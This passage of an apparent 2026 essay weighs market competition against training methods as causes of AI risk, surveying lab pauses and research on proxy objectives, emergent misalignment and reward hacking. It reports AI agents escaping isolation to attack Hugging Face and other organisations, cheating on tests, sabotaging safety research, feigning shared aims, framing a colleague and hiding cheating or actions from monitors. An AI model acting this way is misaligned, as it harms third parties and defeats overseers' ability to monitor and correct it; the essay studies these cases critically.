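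Anthropic defended its position at greater length in June 2026, when it called for a coordinated slowdown. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without giving the world the time it needs to deliberate. Several leading laboratories, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that such a conditional pledge requires no sacrifice, because at least one rival will always refuse. Both points seem largely right. A developer may have good reasons not to stop alone, but its willingness to stop if everyone else does is weak evidence that it would accept a loss.

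One could also defend the original policy as a trial of practices that governments might later require, a purpose that doesn't depend on Anthropic keeping every promise for ever. GovAI says that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But without the pledge, outsiders no longer know in advance what is supposed to happen if the precautions aren't ready, and they have to trust the company's judgement when the pressure to continue is greatest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless.

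### The pauses of 2026

Within a year of dropping the pledge, Anthropic had paused some of its training anyway, and so had OpenAI. The table lists the main decisions in rough order.

| Decision | Extent | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its frontier training (August) | two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments (August) | several weeks | its models broke into three organisations |
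| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | a model in training reached an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | a planned release | its researchers raised safety concerns |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | at least six weeks | no incident, according to the company |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources towards safety in August. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune (2026), and also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old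 work, but that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI's September pause also ended quickly. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue doing so until it has adequate safeguards. If that restriction makes training slower or less useful, it could set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did.

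Anthropic's share prospectus shows that caution can serve a company's interests. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. A developer whose agents had hacked another company would have had good reason to stop and repair its defences, even if it cared only about its share price.

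Such pauses are therefore weak evidence about motives. Suppose you think OpenAI is equally likely to care only about profit or to also care about safety for its own sake. You might expect a company that cares only about profit to pause 90% of the time after a public break-in, and one that also cares about safety to pause 95% of the time. Seeing a pause should then raise your estimate that OpenAI cares about safety for its own sake from 50% to only 51%, or 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90). Five independent pauses would raise it to just 57%. But if nobody outside the company was demanding a pause, and you expected the first company to pause 20% of the time and the second 50% of the time, a single pause would raise your estimate from 50% to 71%.

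The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls between these cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a release can be expensive because models become outdated so quickly. But customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, and a court might not sympathise with a company that ignored its own researchers' warnings.

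### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as a response to embarrassment. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees were moving from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

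The financial cost of a six-week pause in pretraining is hard to estimate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives figures from the company's prospectus, including revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it was available. Six weeks of that capacity would cost about $4.3 billion, but Anthropic could still use it to serve customers or do safety research. Losing ground to competitors may matter more than the money. StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause could use up half of a three-month lead.

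TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a skeptical account of Anthropic's pretraining delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors, before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. TechTrenches still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

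Part of the delay also had a commercial reason. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product without paying to develop it, so a company would want to protect the weights even if the model were harmless. Moving 100 people to alignment is harder to explain commercially, though better alignment can also improve a product.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, after the company had raised $81 billion in its share offering earlier that month. TechTrenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a widely followed index, so the essay may not explain the rise. Still, nothing in the price suggests that investors saw six weeks as a serious loss. A company can be both cautious and greedy if its shareholders reward caution.

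Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, and the delay may also have spared Anthropic blame for misuse of the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That is fair, since Anthropic in February dropped its pledge to pause and in November delayed its next model.

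Self-interest can justify many pauses, but not all the ones that would be worthwhile for society. Suppose a pause costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $950 billion. The pause saves the company money on average if it lowers that chance by more than 2 percentage points, since 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion. Counting everyone's losses, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 0.1 points. A company that cares only about itself will skip any pause that lowers the chance by between 0.1 and 2 points, so only a pause in that range would show that it cares about other people. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the pauses of 2026 were in that range, because nobody has published the necessary numbers.

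The pauses were also short compared with what some critics think is necessary. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Anthropic's steps a move in the right direction but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what used to take 92 weeks.

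### Motives other than money

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he started out as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the most effective way to do it. Someone with this ambition has a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on profit, because patients may die while they wait for a cure. A less noble reason is the desire for credit. Scientists have raced to publish first when credit was the only prize, and the first superintelligence would bring its makers more credit than most discoveries.

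Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because those practices attract good staff and customers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for talent makes AI safer, an effect that the simple race models leave out. His evidence comes from his own experience, though, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

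The strategy works best for a company that is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. To stay ahead, Anthropic has to train expensive models and sell them. A sincere believer in its mission and an ordinary profit-seeker would therefore make many of the same decisions, and an outsider could not use those decisions to tell which was which. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. They could accept losses that ordinary shareholders would refuse, but on his reading Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and it has to earn or raise that money.

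Fear of a worse rival is the motive that best fits Armstrong's model, because it amounts to high enmity. One of Amodei's reasons for opposing a complete pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Removing the profit would not reassure anyone who expects a dictatorship to win the race.

A few prominent people would not see the end of human control as a disaster. In his Jacobin cover story of January 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, have said that AI may rightly succeed humanity. In the earlier example of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm with no rivals stopped because its loss of 100 in a disaster outweighed its gain of 10 from success. If its founder saw nothing wrong with being replaced, the loss would fall to zero and the firm would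 expect to gain 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it would go ahead. The 10 could stand for fame or scientific achievement as easily as for money. In this case a profit-seeker would be safer to have in charge, because they would have the ordinary wish to keep their property and stay alive. It is much less clear that anyone's belief in AI succession has changed a decision about releasing or training a model.

Most evidence about these motives comes from the people who have them, and they have an interest in how they appear. Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This doesn't make him insincere, and Coxon, who gave up shares to criticise the industry, thought AI developers' fears were genuine. But people can misjudge their own motives, particularly when the same choice serves their mission and makes them richer.

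### Too few companies and too little time

Even a complete and honest account of every decision would not show whether profit caused it, because there is no good comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and depend on investors with similar expectations. They also react to each other, so two pauses are not independent observations. To isolate the effect of profit, we would want to compare them with a frontier developer that had the same technology and rivals but no investors, and none exists.

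Too many other things changed during the same two years to identify a single cause. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, its models had become more capable, its rivals were close and the regulation it had hoped for had not arrived. Any of these could have been decisive, and they might be hard to separate even with access to every email. The pauses are just as hard to explain, because they followed several accidents and came when governments were paying much more attention.

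Companies also choose much of what the public sees. They announce their pauses, but they have less reason to announce when they cut corners and nothing happened. KTVU says that Google disclosed in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May. Outside evaluators could correct some of this bias, but they also see only part of what happens. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

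A dispute at OpenAI that became public in October shows how hard it can be to establish even a single motive. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had raised concerns about possible new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand or control. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel to independent oversight. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings.

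Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the confidential evidence. But competition limits outside scrutiny either way, because the design details that would help a safety researcher judge a model would also help a rival copy it. Anthropic has given METR's staff access similar to an employee's, though it too tells its employees not to share model architectures with METR.

Finally, we can observe only the companies that kept competing. A developer that stopped for two years to make its models safer would fall behind the frontier and drop out of any comparison of frontier developers. If the most careful companies leave or never start, competition looks less harmful than it is. The people who run AI companies could also look more reckless than people in general, even if competition had not changed anyone's behaviour and had only selected those already willing to take the risk.

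## Do models misbehave because of the market or because of training?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some people on the left argued that misaligned AI probably comes from free-market arms races rather than from the technology. If they are right, a public laboratory with no rivals and no hurry should produce systems that do what people intend. Armstrong's race model makes the same assumption, but people who hold the distinct-risk view reject it. Developers make AI capable largely by rewarding it for results they can measure, and this can also teach it things that nobody intended.

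### What a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when an AI's score covers only some of the things people care about. In a simple example, a town divides ten units of land between housing, *x*, and parks, *y*. Its welfare is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An even split, (5, 5), gives a welfare of 3.22. An AI scored only on housing moves the town to (9, 1), which raises its score from 5 to 9 but lowers welfare to 2.20. Moving further, to (9.99, 0.01), adds only 0.99 to the score but lowers welfare to −2.30.

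The example does not assume a profit motive, so the AI could belong to a property developer or to a ministry with a housing target. If the town had started at (1, 9), the same AI would have made people better off until the town reached (5, 5), so a good early record would not show that the AI's goal was safe.

In the general result, people value any number of attributes of the world, but the AI's proxy counts only some of them. The AI keeps raising the proxy as far as physical limits allow. If it settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could give up a little more of that attribute to gain something the proxy counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that welfare eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either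 impossible or worse than that level, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring welfare below it.

Their own example is a social media feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows how such a feed changes, using invented values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

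| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Advertising and the profit motive may explain why a company counts clicks, but they don't explain why leaving other things out does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually left people worse off than at the start. A public broadcaster that rewarded its system for diversity and well-being, for example, would lose engagement quality.

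The result depends on the AI pursuing a fixed proxy indefinitely and having no other reason to care about people. One way to avoid it is to stop the AI from changing anything the proxy omits, which is hard when nobody can list those things. Another is for people to keep revising the proxy. At (9, 1), a little more park is worth about nine times as much as the same amount of housing, so a person who could revise the proxy would start rewarding parks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can guarantee steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources, doesn't obstruct the people making them, and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

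Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a harsher conclusion about very capable systems. They study objectives that judge an AI by outcomes alone, such as whether it cured cancer. In their comparison, a humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective would rearrange the whole world to suit that objective, and the result would probably be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes.

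A real objective is better than a random one because it contains some information about what people want. But under the conditions Marklund and colleagues assume, developers would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to keep a sufficiently capable agent above the threshold. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a million choices convey at most a million bits. The researchers also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount, with the same flawed objective, both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable.

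The agent in these proofs finds the best possible plan for its objective, which present models don't come close to doing. They also learn much from human writing before anyone rewards them for results, which is how GPT-4o could rule out giving people tumours in Thorstad's cancer example. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that reward an AI for acting as a person would rather than for the outcome. The proofs therefore don't establish that real systems will end in catastrophe, but they do refute the idea that misalignment needs a market, because the designer in both models wants to improve people's lives and has no competitors.

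### Training a model to win customers

The best experimental evidence for blaming the market comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which takes its title from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

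El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
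| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. But most of the increases were small. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is a change from 1.66% to 4.79%, and misrepresentation in sales rose by fewer than four pitches in a thousand.

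Dishonesty and success didn't always rise together either. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, while Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but were barely more successful. When El and Zou replaced the audience with people described only by traits such as age, education and income, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18% relative to their original rates. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou also asked real people to compare pitches by the original and trained Llama models, and they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. That is good evidence that the simulated customers had realistic tastes, though it doesn't show that people liked the false claims.

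El and Zou conclude that market competition can erode alignment. Their experiment is a slightly awkward test of this, because the same model wrote both of the competing messages used in training. A monopolist could use the same method to find out which of two pitches its customers preferred. The elections task involves votes rather than money, and a health ministry could tune its leaflets in the same way. All three tasks reward the model for pleasing people who can't check what they read. Markets create many such situations and pay well for success in them, so the experiment supports the view that profit contributes to the problem, although political parties would still want votes if nobody could make a profit.

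The companies that sell AI can also restrict such training. OpenAI's commercial service rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on it. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Narrow lessons that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues produced much stranger behaviour without any audience. As *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes, Betley's team gave GPT-4o extra training on examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that it was willing to kill humans or wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

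*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code gave bad answers, but models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough on their own to cause the effect. A plausible explanation is that a model that learns to give people flawed code without telling them also learns to act like someone who would do that. The best-known rate of bad answers, 20%, came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

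Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got the same effect. They then asked 12 open models to complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models were consistently worse after training on insecure code than on secure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, the researchers could avoid it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

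Later work in 2026 also found that the effect is real but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein found it mainly in the largest models, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 sets of training data. Of the behaviours measured, deception increased most consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily small details can mislead researchers. A few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

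Few companies would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but they do reward models for passing tests. This allows *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a program can make it quit before the tests run, so that the checker finds no failures. The model can also recognise the test questions and return the expected answers without solving anything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to developers' need to compress complicated human values into a single number or a pass-or-fail check. Developers face this form of the incomplete proxy every day.

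In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave more broadly, as training on insecure code can. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team told a model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data. They then trained it on coding tasks that the company had used to train its real products. Once the model had learned to cheat on the tests for these tasks, it also misbehaved elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims.

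Their most reliable remedy is to tell the model in its training instructions that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheats on the tests, but the other bad behaviour mostly doesn't follow. Presumably the model no longer learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules.

### The same behaviour without a company

Golechha, Black and Bloom work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so their attempt to repeat the Anthropic experiment is also a small test of what happens in a public laboratory. They used two open models from OpenAI and two Olmo models from a nonprofit institute. The models regularly learned to hack, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs that used invented documents, the four Olmo models that learned to hack averaged misbehaviour rates between 5.7% and 12.8% across six tests. The two OpenAI models did not learn to hack in those runs.

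Most of the Olmo models' misbehaviour came from a single test. The AI plays an assistant at a trading firm, learns that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and then has a chance to frame a colleague. One small Olmo model, built by a nonprofit and trained by a government body, framed the colleague in 65% of trials. Courtiers framed their rivals long before trading firms existed, which weakens the possible reply that the model learned office politics from text written in capitalist societies.

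Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, provide a more direct comparison. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model misbehaved more on unrelated tasks as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed misbehaved less than those that learned to cheat. None of the runs involved commercial pressure, so it can't explain the difference.

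The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. In interviews the model then approved of reward hacking, and it kept to this view when they argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with average misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A conscientious public owner who relied on interviews would have thought the training had worked.

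All these researchers wanted to produce misbehaviour, and they made cheating easy. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published than successful ones. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a careful developer would produce a misbehaving model by accident, but they show that training can produce one when nobody involved is trying to make money from it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

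The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because nobody set it up as an experiment on misalignment. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in its hacking test. They were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and many of the tests researchers use to measure them. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

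OpenAI did not notice the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It said it had not been monitoring the agents' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

If METR is right, the agents were pursuing a score and attacked another company's computers to learn more about it. That looks like reward hacking on a much larger scale. OpenAI's desire for profit seems unlikely to have given them this aim, since the attack earned the company nothing and caused it a great deal of trouble. A public laboratory that used the same training would probably have had agents that behaved similarly. It might well have run the same test too, because governments also have reasons to want to know how well an AI can hack.

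A public laboratory might have been more careful about isolation and monitoring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents in a large test try to break out, a 20% chance that the isolation fails if they try, and a 90% chance that nobody notices in time. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9%. Better monitoring that cut the last figure to 30% would reduce the chance of a successful attack to 3%. Better training that made the agents a third as likely to try would have the same effect. On these invented numbers, people who blame OpenAI's negligence and people who blame its training methods are both right, and either improvement alone would prevent two-thirds of successful attacks.

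Monitoring also has technical limits, however much an owner spends on it. Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models cheated after writing a chain of thought that looked like an honest attempt at the problem, so someone reading it would have missed the cheating. This happened more often when the training method strongly discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour.

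### What commerce still decides

The best reply for supporters of the continuation view is to concede that the technology is part of the problem. They can accept that any developer might train a model that cheats, and point out that commercial incentives still determine the objectives, the pace of development and the spending on oversight.

Companies have a strong reason to train models on coding, because customers pay for it and a computer can mark the results automatically. But automatic marking also makes cheating possible. Competition may leave people less time to correct mistakes, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, corrections work only if the AI changes the world slowly enough. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting capability, which is even harder for a company whose customers are paying for capability. OpenAI's failure to read what its agents were writing is the kind of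 omission one would expect from a developer in a hurry, but nobody has shown that haste was the reason.

This reply is convincing about oversight, but less so about objectives. Governments also need software, and a public laboratory would be just as tempted to use tests that a computer can mark. Commercial incentives sometimes help. Customers don't want an AI programmer that fakes its test results, and Pinter's model shows how market prices can discourage an agent from diverting effort to this. Anthropic, itself a company, published the remedy of telling models that hacking is acceptable, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after their models had attacked other organisations.

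A version of El and Zou's experiment could measure part of what competition adds. Researchers could train some models for an audience that can check facts and others for one that can't, then compare models with and without a rival in each group. If dishonesty rose only when the audience couldn't check, the proxy would be the cause. If it rose further whenever there was a rival, competition would be adding to it. El and Zou suggest training on feedback from real people, who may notice false claims and penalize them.

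No such experiment can settle whether a public laboratory would have read its agents' chains of thought when OpenAI did not. That depends on how carefully public institutions act under their own pressures, and governments ran dangerous projects long before language models existed.

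## Dangerous technology outside capitalism

Garrison Lovely's Jacobin cover story summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". When he shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2024, Erich Grunewald, a regular contributor to the site, agreed that competition under capitalism makes AI safety harder but doubted that another economic system would do much better. The Soviet Union had developed nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. Grunewald thought it had been no safer, and cited the escape of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. He also cited China, where he thought AI followed the state's priorities much more than free competition.

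Another commenter argued that capitalism should still produce advanced AI sooner, because AI progress depends mainly on accumulating computers and capitalism pays people for owning them. A planned economy could in theory spend 20% of its output on computers, but the officials who approved this would gain little more from it than anyone else. Grunewald accepted that capitalism is probably faster, but he thought the difference was too small to make the economic system a useful way of looking at existential risk. Nobody in the exchange estimated the difference. A ten-year difference would matter a great deal, because researchers could use the time to work out how to make AI safe.

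Lovely replied that firms and governments want different things. A firm that automates its workers' jobs can become much more profitable. A government might gain growth and military power from AGI but lose stability and popular support, which it also cares about. He added that governments are more likely to pay for preventing a catastrophe, while firms tend to leave the cost to everyone else. But he also reported that the philosopher David Chalmers told him in an interview that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build AGI too. Lovely said he was describing the world as it is, where the leading laboratories are all corporations.

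To illustrate his point about costs, suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the world's expected losses from an AI disaster by $50 billion. A company that would bear 1% of the losses saves only $0.5 billion, so it skips the precaution. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if losses fall evenly, a United States government that counts all its citizens' losses saves $2 billion and pays for the precaution. But a government that gave its citizens' losses only a tenth of their weight, because nobody could vote it out or sue it, would count a saving of $0.2 billion and skip it too. Lovely's argument therefore depends on whether anything makes a government count its people's losses, and the Soviet cases are a good test of that.

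### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American intelligence analysts later re-examined their satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

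Proof took much longer. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, traced where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died further south along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat was unlikely to cause deaths in that pattern, so they concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site.

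The American researchers had travelled to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who led them, had wondered whether people would throw them out for asking about anthrax, but "Everybody gave them tea and cake," according to Brickley's profile *Matthew Meselson*. The team also worked with local pathologists and found documents that Soviet officials had failed to confiscate. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Soviet and Russian officials had spent ten years blaming diseased meat or natural causes. A few doctors in Sverdlovsk knew enough to doubt this at the time but could not safely say so in public.

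Infection Control Today attributes the leak to a faulty filter and puts the deaths at nearly 70. It also reports that the leak came from a weapons programme that the Soviet Union secretly maintained and expanded for decades after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

The arms race therefore continued after one side had left it. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later emigrated to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The treaty provided for no inspections that could have changed their minds. If their disbelief was widely shared, a state may keep racing simply because it believes it has a rival.

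### The reactor at Chernobyl

Chernobyl is a better test than Sverdlovsk of how a planned economy handles dangerous technology when there is no immediate military threat, because it was a civilian power station. Sverdlovsk was a weapons site, so what happened there could be attributed to the Cold War.

In August 1986 Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the operators were mostly to blame for the Chernobyl accident, and the agency's safety advisers at first largely accepted this. In 1992 the advisers revised their account in a report known as INSAG-7, which put much more weight on the reactor's design. Chernobyl's reactors used graphite to keep the nuclear reaction going and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that drive the reaction. Steam absorbed fewer of them, so under some conditions boiling sped up the reaction, which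 boiled more water.

The reactor's second flaw was in the control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction. Each had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly strengthened the reaction there. On 26 April 1986 the operators had raised nearly all the rods during a test, and when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe.

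Engineers had noticed the problem with the rods in 1983, while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told other power stations and promised changes, but didn't make them before the accident. INSAG-7 says there was apparently a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. It still criticised the operators, who had put the reactor into a state that their procedures didn't cover and no independent safety body had examined.

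The Chernobyl disaster happened without shareholders. A ministry with a target for electricity has its own reason to keep a flawed reactor running, because repairs reduce output this year and the accident may never come. The ministry treated output as a proxy for success, much as a company treats revenue. Secrecy made things worse, since operators who knew that the emergency shutdown button could cause a power surge might have stopped the test much earlier. The government also kept quiet after the explosion and announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

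### Seventy years of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is among the best-documented commercial cases to compare with the Soviet ones. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which is uneven burning that wastes fuel and damages the engine. Alcohol also worked, but General Motors could not control its sale with a patent. The leaded fuel went on sale in 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company to sell the additive.

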